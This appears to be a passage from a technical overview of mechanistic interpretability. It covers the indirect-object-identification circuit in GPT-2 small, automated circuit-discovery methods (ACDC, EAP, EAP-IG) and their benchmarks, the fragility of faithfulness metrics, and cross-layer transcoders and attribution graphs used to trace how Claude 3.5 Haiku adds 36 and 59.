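To find those, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one component on another along a chosen route. It uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name repeats there, so nothing marks one name as the answer. To measure how a sender head affects a receiver:

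1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender its corrupted output and hold all other heads at their clean outputs. Record what the receiver would now get as its query, key or value.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only that one input to the receiver with the recorded version, and let everything after it run normally.

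The change in the logit difference measures the route's effect. Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks the routes through them, whereas ordinary activation patching would let the sender's corrupted output reach every later component. The receiver can also be the final residual stream, in which case the method measures the sender's effect on the logits that does not pass through other heads.

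Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. They sorted the heads they found into seven classes, listed here roughly in the order in which the model uses them:

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | Record that the previous token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal where it is |
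| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Final "to" | Turn later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Final "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Final "to" | Take over when the name movers fail |

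### Working back from "Mary"

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. The three name movers place an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at various names through each head's OV circuit. The name was among the five highest logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The two negative name movers lower the name's logit just as reliably. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong answer incurs a high loss in training.

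Using path patching into the name movers' queries, Wang and colleagues identified four earlier heads that affect which name the name movers copy. When they corrupted the routes from these heads, the name movers gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these S-inhibition heads because the heads suppress attention to the subject of the sentence.

An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where "John" first occurred. To separate the two signals, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the name signal alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position signal alone lowered it to −0.99, which means "John" then had the higher logit. Reversing both gave −3.16. The heads use both signals, but position matters more. The position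 signal seems to be relative, since adding text at the start of the prompt left the result unchanged.

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", yet they send information about where the first one is. Some earlier head must have written that information at the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell at least 88 percent as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8 percent of that effect.

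The induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", using information that a previous-token head wrote there, as they would when predicting "went". Unexpectedly, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". So knowing what a head does on repeated random text isn't enough to predict how a larger circuit will use it. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the pointer is encoded.

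They also left the MLPs out of the analysis. Disabling any one MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of these together destroyed the behaviour. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between positions but leaves the MLPs' contribution unexplained.

### Backup heads and three tests of the circuit

Disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues added the eight with the largest effects to the circuit. Four of these already behaved much like name movers, while the others fit that pattern less closely, for example by attending equally to both names. One of the negative name movers also began to favour the correct answer. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the cause is dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network and so encourages spare capacity.

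This much redundancy makes a circuit hard to validate, so they set three tests. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. They ran the circuit alone by replacing the activity of each component outside it with that component's average over prompts with three unrelated names.

A circuit C is faithful if its score, F(C), is close to the full model's score, F(M). The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's score.

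A faithful circuit can still leave out spare parts. For completeness, the circuit and the model should also respond alike when both lose the same set of heads K:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

If the circuit contained the name movers but not their backups, removing the name movers would cripple the circuit but hardly affect the model. Nobody can try every K, so the researchers tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets chosen by a search to make the circuit and the model differ. The circuit did well on the random sets and whole classes, but the search found sets that produced differences as large as 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

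Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing v along with K has a clearly different effect from removing K alone. Every head passed, but the threshold was low, and removing some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1 percent of its original value.

A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads was about as faithful as the full one. The class-by-class test showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the adversarial search found similarly large failures in both. The full circuit's faithfulness score of 87 percent is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because quite different selections of heads can score about the same.

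Knowing the circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict when GPT-2 would fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They put a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two halves of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. On these prompts, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so the added text alone wasn't responsible. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

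### Removing edges one at a time

This analysis took a lot of patching and judgement. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLPs, input and output, so researchers wanted to automate the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced the ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) algorithm, which starts with the whole model and prunes it.

Let G be the full model and H the part that remains. When H runs on a clean prompt, every removed edge carries its activity from the corrupted prompt. ACDC compares the two sets of next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, averaged over the prompts:

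D(H) = Σₜ p_G(t) log(p_G(t) / p_H(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t, and the result is zero when G and H make identical predictions. The algorithm is:

1. Set H to the full graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, remove one incoming edge and compute the increase in D.
4. If the increase is less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
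5. Repeat until every edge has had its turn.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. ACDC runs the model separately for each edge, which takes more compute as models grow. The result can also depend on the order in which it tests the edges. If either of two heads is enough for the behaviour, removing the first head's edge changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. The behaviour then depends on the second head, so ACDC keeps that one. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and testing the second head first would have kept the first head instead.

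The paper scored the method against Wang and colleagues' circuit, which has 1,041 edges in this form. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 when a method separates circuit edges perfectly from the rest and about 0.5 for guessing. ACDC reached 0.869 when it pruned to preserve the full set of predictions, measured by KL divergence. Pruning to preserve the logit difference instead lowered this to 0.589. Keeping the KL divergence but replacing removed activity with zeros gave 0.539, hardly better than chance. An older method that ranks components by their gradients scored between 0.79 and 0.84 in all three settings.

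ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers. Removing them improves the logit difference, so an algorithm that tries to keep this number high will discard them. With the KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds. (The reference circuit isn't a perfect standard either, because the people who drew it up may have included unnecessary edges and missed important ones.)

### Estimating every edge at once

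Gradients offer a much cheaper way to score edges. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to a component's input shows how fast the logit difference would change if that input changed slightly. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies this rate by the change that patching would make. For an edge from component u to component v,

effect of patching ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)·∇ᵥM

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the measure M with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. One run on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to score all 32,491 edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) then sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k. Because this ignores the sign of the score, components that oppose the right answer can also be selected.

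The formula treats the model as if it were a straight line between the two prompts, which can go badly wrong. Suppose a head's output is a single number z, and a later component converts it into a logit difference that stops growing once z reaches 1:

M(z) = 4·min(z, 1)

Let z be 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value lowers M from 4 to 0, so the true effect is −4. But the slope of M at z = 2 is 0, so the estimate is (0 − 2)·0 = 0, and the head would look irrelevant under EAP. Using the slope at the corrupted value instead gives (0 − 2)·4 = −8, twice the true effect.

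Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the one-variable case, with m points,

effect ≈ (z′ − z)·(1/m) Σₖ M′(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

With m = 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.6, so the estimate is −3.2. With 25 points it is −3.84, and it gets closer to −4 with more points.

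Their method is called EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, the older technique it borrows. In a real model it blends the embeddings of the whole prompt. If e and e′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, the score of an edge is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)·(1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m

Five points were enough in practice, which took roughly five times as much computation as EAP. Another version blends component outputs instead of the embeddings and takes longer in deeper models. Both versions still score each edge separately, so neither can fully account for edges that matter only in combination.

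Averaging also makes the KL divergence usable. On the clean prompt, the unaltered model matches itself exactly, so the divergence is at its minimum, its gradients are zero, and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. At the blended points, the gradients are no longer zero.

### How good are the circuits?

Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured a circuit's faithfulness by running the model with corrupted activity on every edge outside the circuit. On subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" followed by "are"), EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it underrated the edge from the input to the first MLP. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score and did far better.

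On IOI, though, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while a circuit chosen by real activation patching soon passed 0.8. So saturation can't be the only problem with the gradient estimate. The experiments also showed that sharing components with a known circuit is poor evidence of success. EAP's circuits overlapped heavily with hand-made ones but could still fail, because a single missing edge may cut off everything behind it.

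Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare such methods on equal terms. It covers four tasks and several models and fixes the corrupted prompts in advance. For a circuit C that keeps a share k of the model's edges, faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything corrupted. The benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and computes two areas:

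CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far its behaviour is from the model's. Dropping the negative name movers could push f above 1, which would improve the circuit's CPR but worsen its CMD.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, so that methods could be tested against a circuit nobody had to find by hand. The table gives some of the methods' AUC for recovering that circuit (higher is better) and their CMD on ordinary models (lower is better). The last column uses hard school science questions.

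| Method | Known circuit, AUC | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Gemma-2 2B | Science, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

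EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across all tasks and both measures. Exact activation patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues point out that it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and that it tests edges one at a time.

EAP and EAP-IG both have a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2, but a method can get that score and still find poor small circuits. The integral weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with less than 5 percent of the edges account for only about a twentieth of it. These are the circuits small enough that a person could hope to understand them, and Hanna and colleagues found that both methods fell short on IOI in this range.

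Later work has improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition held by the benchmark's organisers, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. *RelP* (2025) keeps the difference in activity from attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit backwards through a network. On 100 IOI prompts in each of eight models, RelP tracked the results of activation patching more closely than attribution patching did, especially for the MLPs and the residual stream.

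Another variant, EAP-GP, replaces the straight path between the prompts with one that adapts to the model, which takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software toolkit that includes all these gradient methods, and its recommended default is still EAP-IG.

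### Does the score describe the circuit or the test?

All these comparisons rely on faithfulness scores. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit fixed and changed only how they tested it. They ablated either whole heads or single edges, replaced their activity with either average activity or activity from one other prompt, and did so either at every token or only at those the circuit specified. The score, originally 87 percent, ranged from below 0 to above 100 percent. Ablating single edges at specified tokens, which best matched the original hypothesis, gave a median well above 100 percent.

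The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentages are calculated. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100 percent. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower scores on their data.

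Miller and colleagues argue that this is less damning than it looks, because different ablations test different things. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing that edge's activity with activity from another prompt changes nothing, so by that test the edge isn't part of the circuit. It is part of the circuit if the test replaces the activity with zeros, because that destroys the position information. Earlier tests had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with activity from other prompts, so the search methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

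For IOI, zeroing everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit can predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Using averages from similar sentences instead preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice of name. Both tests are reasonable, so a faithfulness score means little unless the ablation is reported with it. MIB makes its rankings fair by fixing one ablation for everyone, but Seth and colleagues warn that a different ablation can reverse them.

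Miller and colleagues also found that the score varies widely between prompts, a problem that stating the ablation doesn't solve. Even with the test held constant, scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The IOI circuit matches the model on average partly because prompts where it outperforms the model offset prompts where it does worse. The circuit also scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second ("Mary and John … John"), so the model may be solving these two kinds of sentence differently.

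### One circuit or several?

The usual search averages each edge's score over all the prompts and returns one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this on prompts that don't share a mechanism. They mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box, and ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1 8B. The circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit found from the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, matching or beating the two specialised circuits.

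Nearly all its edges came from the specialised circuits, with 28 percent in both, 15 percent only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the boxes circuit. The faithfulness score did not show that two mechanisms were present.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. Both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs, one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For IOI, both worked in 3 pairs, one in 14, and neither in 4. In GPT-2 small, both worked in none of the seven IOI pairs.

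These numbers don't mean that GPT-2 has seven ways of choosing a name. A transfer counted as a failure whenever the loss in faithfulness exceeded the sampling noise, so some failures may be mild. One-way transfer could also mean that one mechanism contains the other. Pairs of circuits that didn't transfer in either direction still shared many edges, with a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. On the induction task, in which the model completes a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions, so the variation isn't universal. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

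Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging. Their method, ACC++, explains why a head attended to a particular token on a particular prompt. It splits the head's QK circuit into separate directions and calculates how much each earlier component contributed along each one. It then removes the largest contributions one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called signals, become edges, and the method repeats the process for the heads they came from. The trace uses activity from a single run of the model, with no corrupted prompt, so the choice of ablation that troubled Miller and colleagues doesn't arise in the same form.

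For GPT-2 small on IOI, the traces averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges. They formed distinct clusters by the order of the names, and heads received different signals in different clusters. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that the hand-made circuit suits one order better than the other. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits depended more on smaller differences in wording.

Because ACC++ traces what causes attention, it reveals much less about what the MLPs compute. Many of its signals are also hard to interpret. An automatic procedure found better-than-chance descriptions for 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31 percent in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

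A single circuit can still be a good account of which heads take part in the task. When Franco and colleagues gave models the IOI task in several languages, many of the same heads took part in each, but the signals between them were often specific to the language. A diagram of heads and connections would make these look like one mechanism, even though the signals suggest several. Wang and colleagues' circuit is such a diagram, so even where it includes the right heads, they may be passing different information from one sentence to the next.

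## Adding 36 and 59: attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attention heads can explain much of how a model chooses between two names, because that task is largely a matter of moving information between positions. In arithmetic, attention heads can bring both numbers in "36+59=" to the equals sign, but the model then has to combine them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used activation patching to find where this happens. In Llama3-8B, only a few heads mattered, and each copied information from one position in the problem to the last position. Most of the MLPs took part, and those in the middle and late layers raised the logit of the answer.

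An MLP processes every token, so knowing that it helps with addition reveals little about what it computes. Nikankin and colleagues therefore looked at single neurons. The model still answered correctly when they kept about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late MLPs, or 1.5 percent, and replaced the rest with their average activity. One of these neurons is active on subtraction problems with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. For "226−68=", it slightly raises the logit of 158, and neurons with other patterns raise it too. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a simple pattern of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

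Single neurons were readable here partly because the study looked only at arithmetic. A method for arbitrary prompts has to use features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to trace a model's output back from feature to feature. One of its main examples is how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

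A sparse autoencoder can supply features for the activity before and after an MLP, but it doesn't describe how the first set produces the second. Suppose a neuron inside the MLP outputs ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the strengths of two earlier features. When p is 0.5, a small increase in p has no effect on the output if q is 0, but raises it by the same amount if q is 1. The connection from the first feature to the neuron is therefore 0 on one input and 1 on another, and a typical autoencoder feature combines very many neurons.

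Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid the problem by replacing the MLP. A transcoder receives the MLP's input x and learns to produce the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, in which the second term keeps most features inactive. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d, which is what it writes to the residual stream. For feature i in an earlier layer and feature j in a later one, at the same token,

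direct contribution of i to j = zᵢ (dᵢ·eⱼ)

Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed connection strength that researchers can compute from the weights, as Elhage and colleagues did for attention heads. The same method can show which tokens activate a feature. In GPT-2 small, the tokens whose embeddings most strongly activated one feature included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature represents Polish surnames.

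Transcoder features also seem about as readable as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 of each from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, a difference too small to be meaningful with samples of this size.

### Features that write to several layers

Training a separate transcoder for every layer produces redundant features, because information often stays in the residual stream for many layers and gets a new feature in each. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which two features combine to form a third and all three persist. Separate autoencoders for each layer would use 13 features to represent this, although three would be enough.

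Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) reduce the duplication by letting a feature write to several layers. Let x_ℓ be the residual stream entering the MLP at layer ℓ, and y_ℓ the MLP's output. The CLT computes feature activities a_ℓ and a reconstruction ŷ_ℓ:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

E_ℓ is the encoder matrix for layer ℓ, and Dₖ→ℓ is the decoder matrix that carries layer k's features to layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A feature thus reads from one layer and can help rebuild the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

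All layers train together on the sum of two losses:

L_reconstruction = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c·‖d_ℓ,ᵢ‖·a_ℓ,ᵢ)

Here d_ℓ,ᵢ is all the decoder vectors of feature i joined end to end, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. Without the factor ‖d_ℓ,ᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty without changing the output by halving every activity and doubling every decoder vector. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

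Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. The largest CLT for Haiku, the model whose addition circuit they describe, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and its fit was clearly worse, with an error of 21.7 percent.

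Substituting the CLT for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. The 18-layer model and its replacement had the same most likely next token on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with a probability below 80 percent. This excludes easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

### A replacement model for a single prompt

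A model that disagrees with the original half the time isn't a good basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They start with the general replacement model and, at every layer and position, add a fixed error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. They also hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at the values the original model computed on that prompt.

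The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original because the errors are added back, which would guarantee a match for any CLT. The match is therefore not evidence that the CLT is good, and it doesn't show whether the original reaches the answer by the same steps. As with the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the attention patterns are frozen, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

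In return, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. Consider a feature t with encoder vector e_t. Before the threshold, its input is the dot product of e_t with the residual stream at its layer and position. That stream is a sum of everything that token embeddings, earlier features and error terms have written, either at the same position or at earlier positions from which attention heads carried it. With its attention pattern frozen, a head just multiplies what it carries by a fixed matrix. So if s is an earlier feature with activity a_s, and d_s→ℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, the weight of the connection is

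w_s→t = Σ_ℓ e_t·(J_ℓ→t d_s→ℓ)

The sum runs over the layers from s up to, but not including, the layer of t. J_ℓ→t is the fixed matrix that carries a vector from where s writes it to where t reads it, added up over every route through the residual stream and the attention heads. The edge from s to t in the attribution graph is then

A_s→t = a_s w_s→t

Because the stream is a sum, so is the input to t before its threshold:

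h_t = Σ_s A_s→t

Embeddings and error terms enter this sum in the same way, with their activity set to 1.

Suppose t is a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", with a threshold of 2 (all numbers in this example are invented). A feature for "ends in 6" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. A feature for "add a number ending in 9" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.8, so it contributes 1.6. An error term contributes −0.3. The total is 2.8, which exceeds the threshold, so t's activity is 2.8.

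Within the local replacement model these shares are exact, whereas the gradient scores that Hanna and colleagues used for whole heads and MLPs are estimates. An edge can still understate the effect of removing its source. Without the "ends in 6" feature, the total in the example would be 1.3, which is below the threshold, so t would drop from 2.8 to 0 rather than to 1.3.

### Pruning and grouping

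An attribution graph has nodes for the most likely output tokens, the active features at each position, the token embeddings and the error terms. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and most of them hardly matter. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix N.
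2. Add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges: B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I.
3. Use B to score each node's influence on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Keep the top nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the influence.
4. Multiply each remaining edge by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the top edges that account for about 98 percent of the total.

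If "sum ends in 95" supplies 0.6 of the input to the output token, and "sum ends in 5" supplies 0.5 of the input to "sum ends in 95", then "sum ends in 5" has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on the output token through this path. Taking absolute values keeps features that lower the answer's score. Some of the searches on GPT-2 tended to discard these features.

Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and it removes part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from features and embeddings still in the graph. On a prompt in which the 18-layer model completes an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87. They describe their thresholds as arbitrary, and others have used different ones. *Tracing Multilingual Representations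 in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, kept 95 percent of the edge effect instead of 98.

Researchers then group the remaining features by hand into supernodes. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three separate features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. Researchers group these three because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt and all three feed the same later features. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the supernode for "Group", the model switched to "ADA" with 85 percent probability.

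Grouping is necessary because CLT features are often narrower than the concepts researchers care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In the largest CLT, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. They also tried clustering features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a later method that typically cuts a graph from 600–5,000 features to 200–700, then merges those with the same name and role.

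Any grouping of features depends on their labels, which can be wrong even in arithmetic. Judging from examples in ordinary text, Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a "6 plus 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5". They could correct the label because they could run all 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and plot each feature's activity on a 100 × 100 grid. A feature for "the meaning of this sentence is unclear" can't be tested on every possible case.

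### What cross-layer features gain

Ameisen and colleagues also built graphs for the 18-layer model with ordinary transcoders, one per layer and 10 million features in all. On the capital-city analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. The extra steps came from paths such as one of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each of which activated the next. The CLT reduced these to features in the first layer.

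A longer path is more likely to pass through an error node. If 80 percent of the input at every step comes from readable nodes, a two-step path is readable 64 percent of the time and a four-step path 41 percent. This probably explains the scores on a prompt about patent examiners. Completeness was about the same for both methods, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for ordinary transcoders. But the replacement score, which is the share of paths from prompt to output that avoided error nodes, was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for ordinary transcoders.

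The shorter paths may leave out steps that occur in the original model. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the CLT's simpler graph is wrong about it. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that a causal description based on cross-layer features would probably differ from what happens in the model.

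CLTs also need many more decoder weights than ordinary transcoders, but Ameisen and colleagues found them at least as good for a fixed training budget. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring features and attribution graphs, the first open software for tracing such graphs used ordinary transcoders and added CLTs later. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their CLTs, but on different models and prompts from those in *Circuit Tracing*.

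### Two routes to 95

The addition prompt is "calc: 36+59=". Haiku answers 100 percent of problems of this form correctly, and the 18-layer model answers 98.6 percent correctly. Both use similar kinds of features, but Haiku's are more precise.

Early features at "36" and "59" represent several properties of each number. One is active for numbers that end in 6, and also for "six" and "June". Others are active for numbers near 30, exactly 36, numbers that end in 9, or numbers near 59. Attention heads carry this information to the equals sign, where most of the computation happens.

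The graph splits there into two routes, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size. The size route has a coarser and a finer branch. The labels below come from the diagram in *Circuit Tracing*, where "~" means "roughly" and "_" stands for any preceding digits.

| Stage | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the two numbers | _6 and _9 | ~30, 36, 59 and ~59 |
| Instruction to add a number | add _9 | add ~57 |
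| Particular pairs of numbers | _6 + _9 | ~36 + ~60 and ~40 + ~50 |
| Properties of the sum | sum = _5 | sum ~92 |

Both routes feed a feature for sums that end in 95, which would also respond to a sum of 195. This feature raises the logit of "95". Neither route needs to be precise on its own. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the size route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the last digit identifies it as 95.

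The size route estimates the whole sum, and the tens digit comes from that estimate. The graph contains no step that carries a 1 to the tens, as a child would when adding these numbers on paper. Intermediate features also affect the output directly. For example, the "_6 + _9" feature raises the logits of all numbers that end in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last few layers.

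### Why the sum needs an intermediate step

The "_6 + _9" feature works like one entry in an addition table, so Ameisen and colleagues call it a lookup-table feature. They prove that the model needs this intermediate step because it can't compute "sum = _5" directly from the two numbers.

Take a feature that reads the two numbers a and b before anything has combined them. Each number makes its own contribution to the feature's input, and the contributions add up:

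h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c

where p and q can be any functions and c is a constant. Now suppose that the feature should be active exactly when the sum is 5. It must be active for 1+4 and for 2+3. But

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) + 2c = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If θ is the feature's threshold, both terms on the left exceed θ, so their sum exceeds 2θ. The two terms on the right have the same sum, so at least one of them also exceeds θ. The feature is therefore active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint because the four problems are the corners of a parallelogram on the grid of possible inputs.

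The constraint also applies to last digits. A feature that is active for 6+9 and 7+8, whose sums both end in 5, must also be active for at least one of 6+8 and 7+9, whose sums end in 4 and 6.

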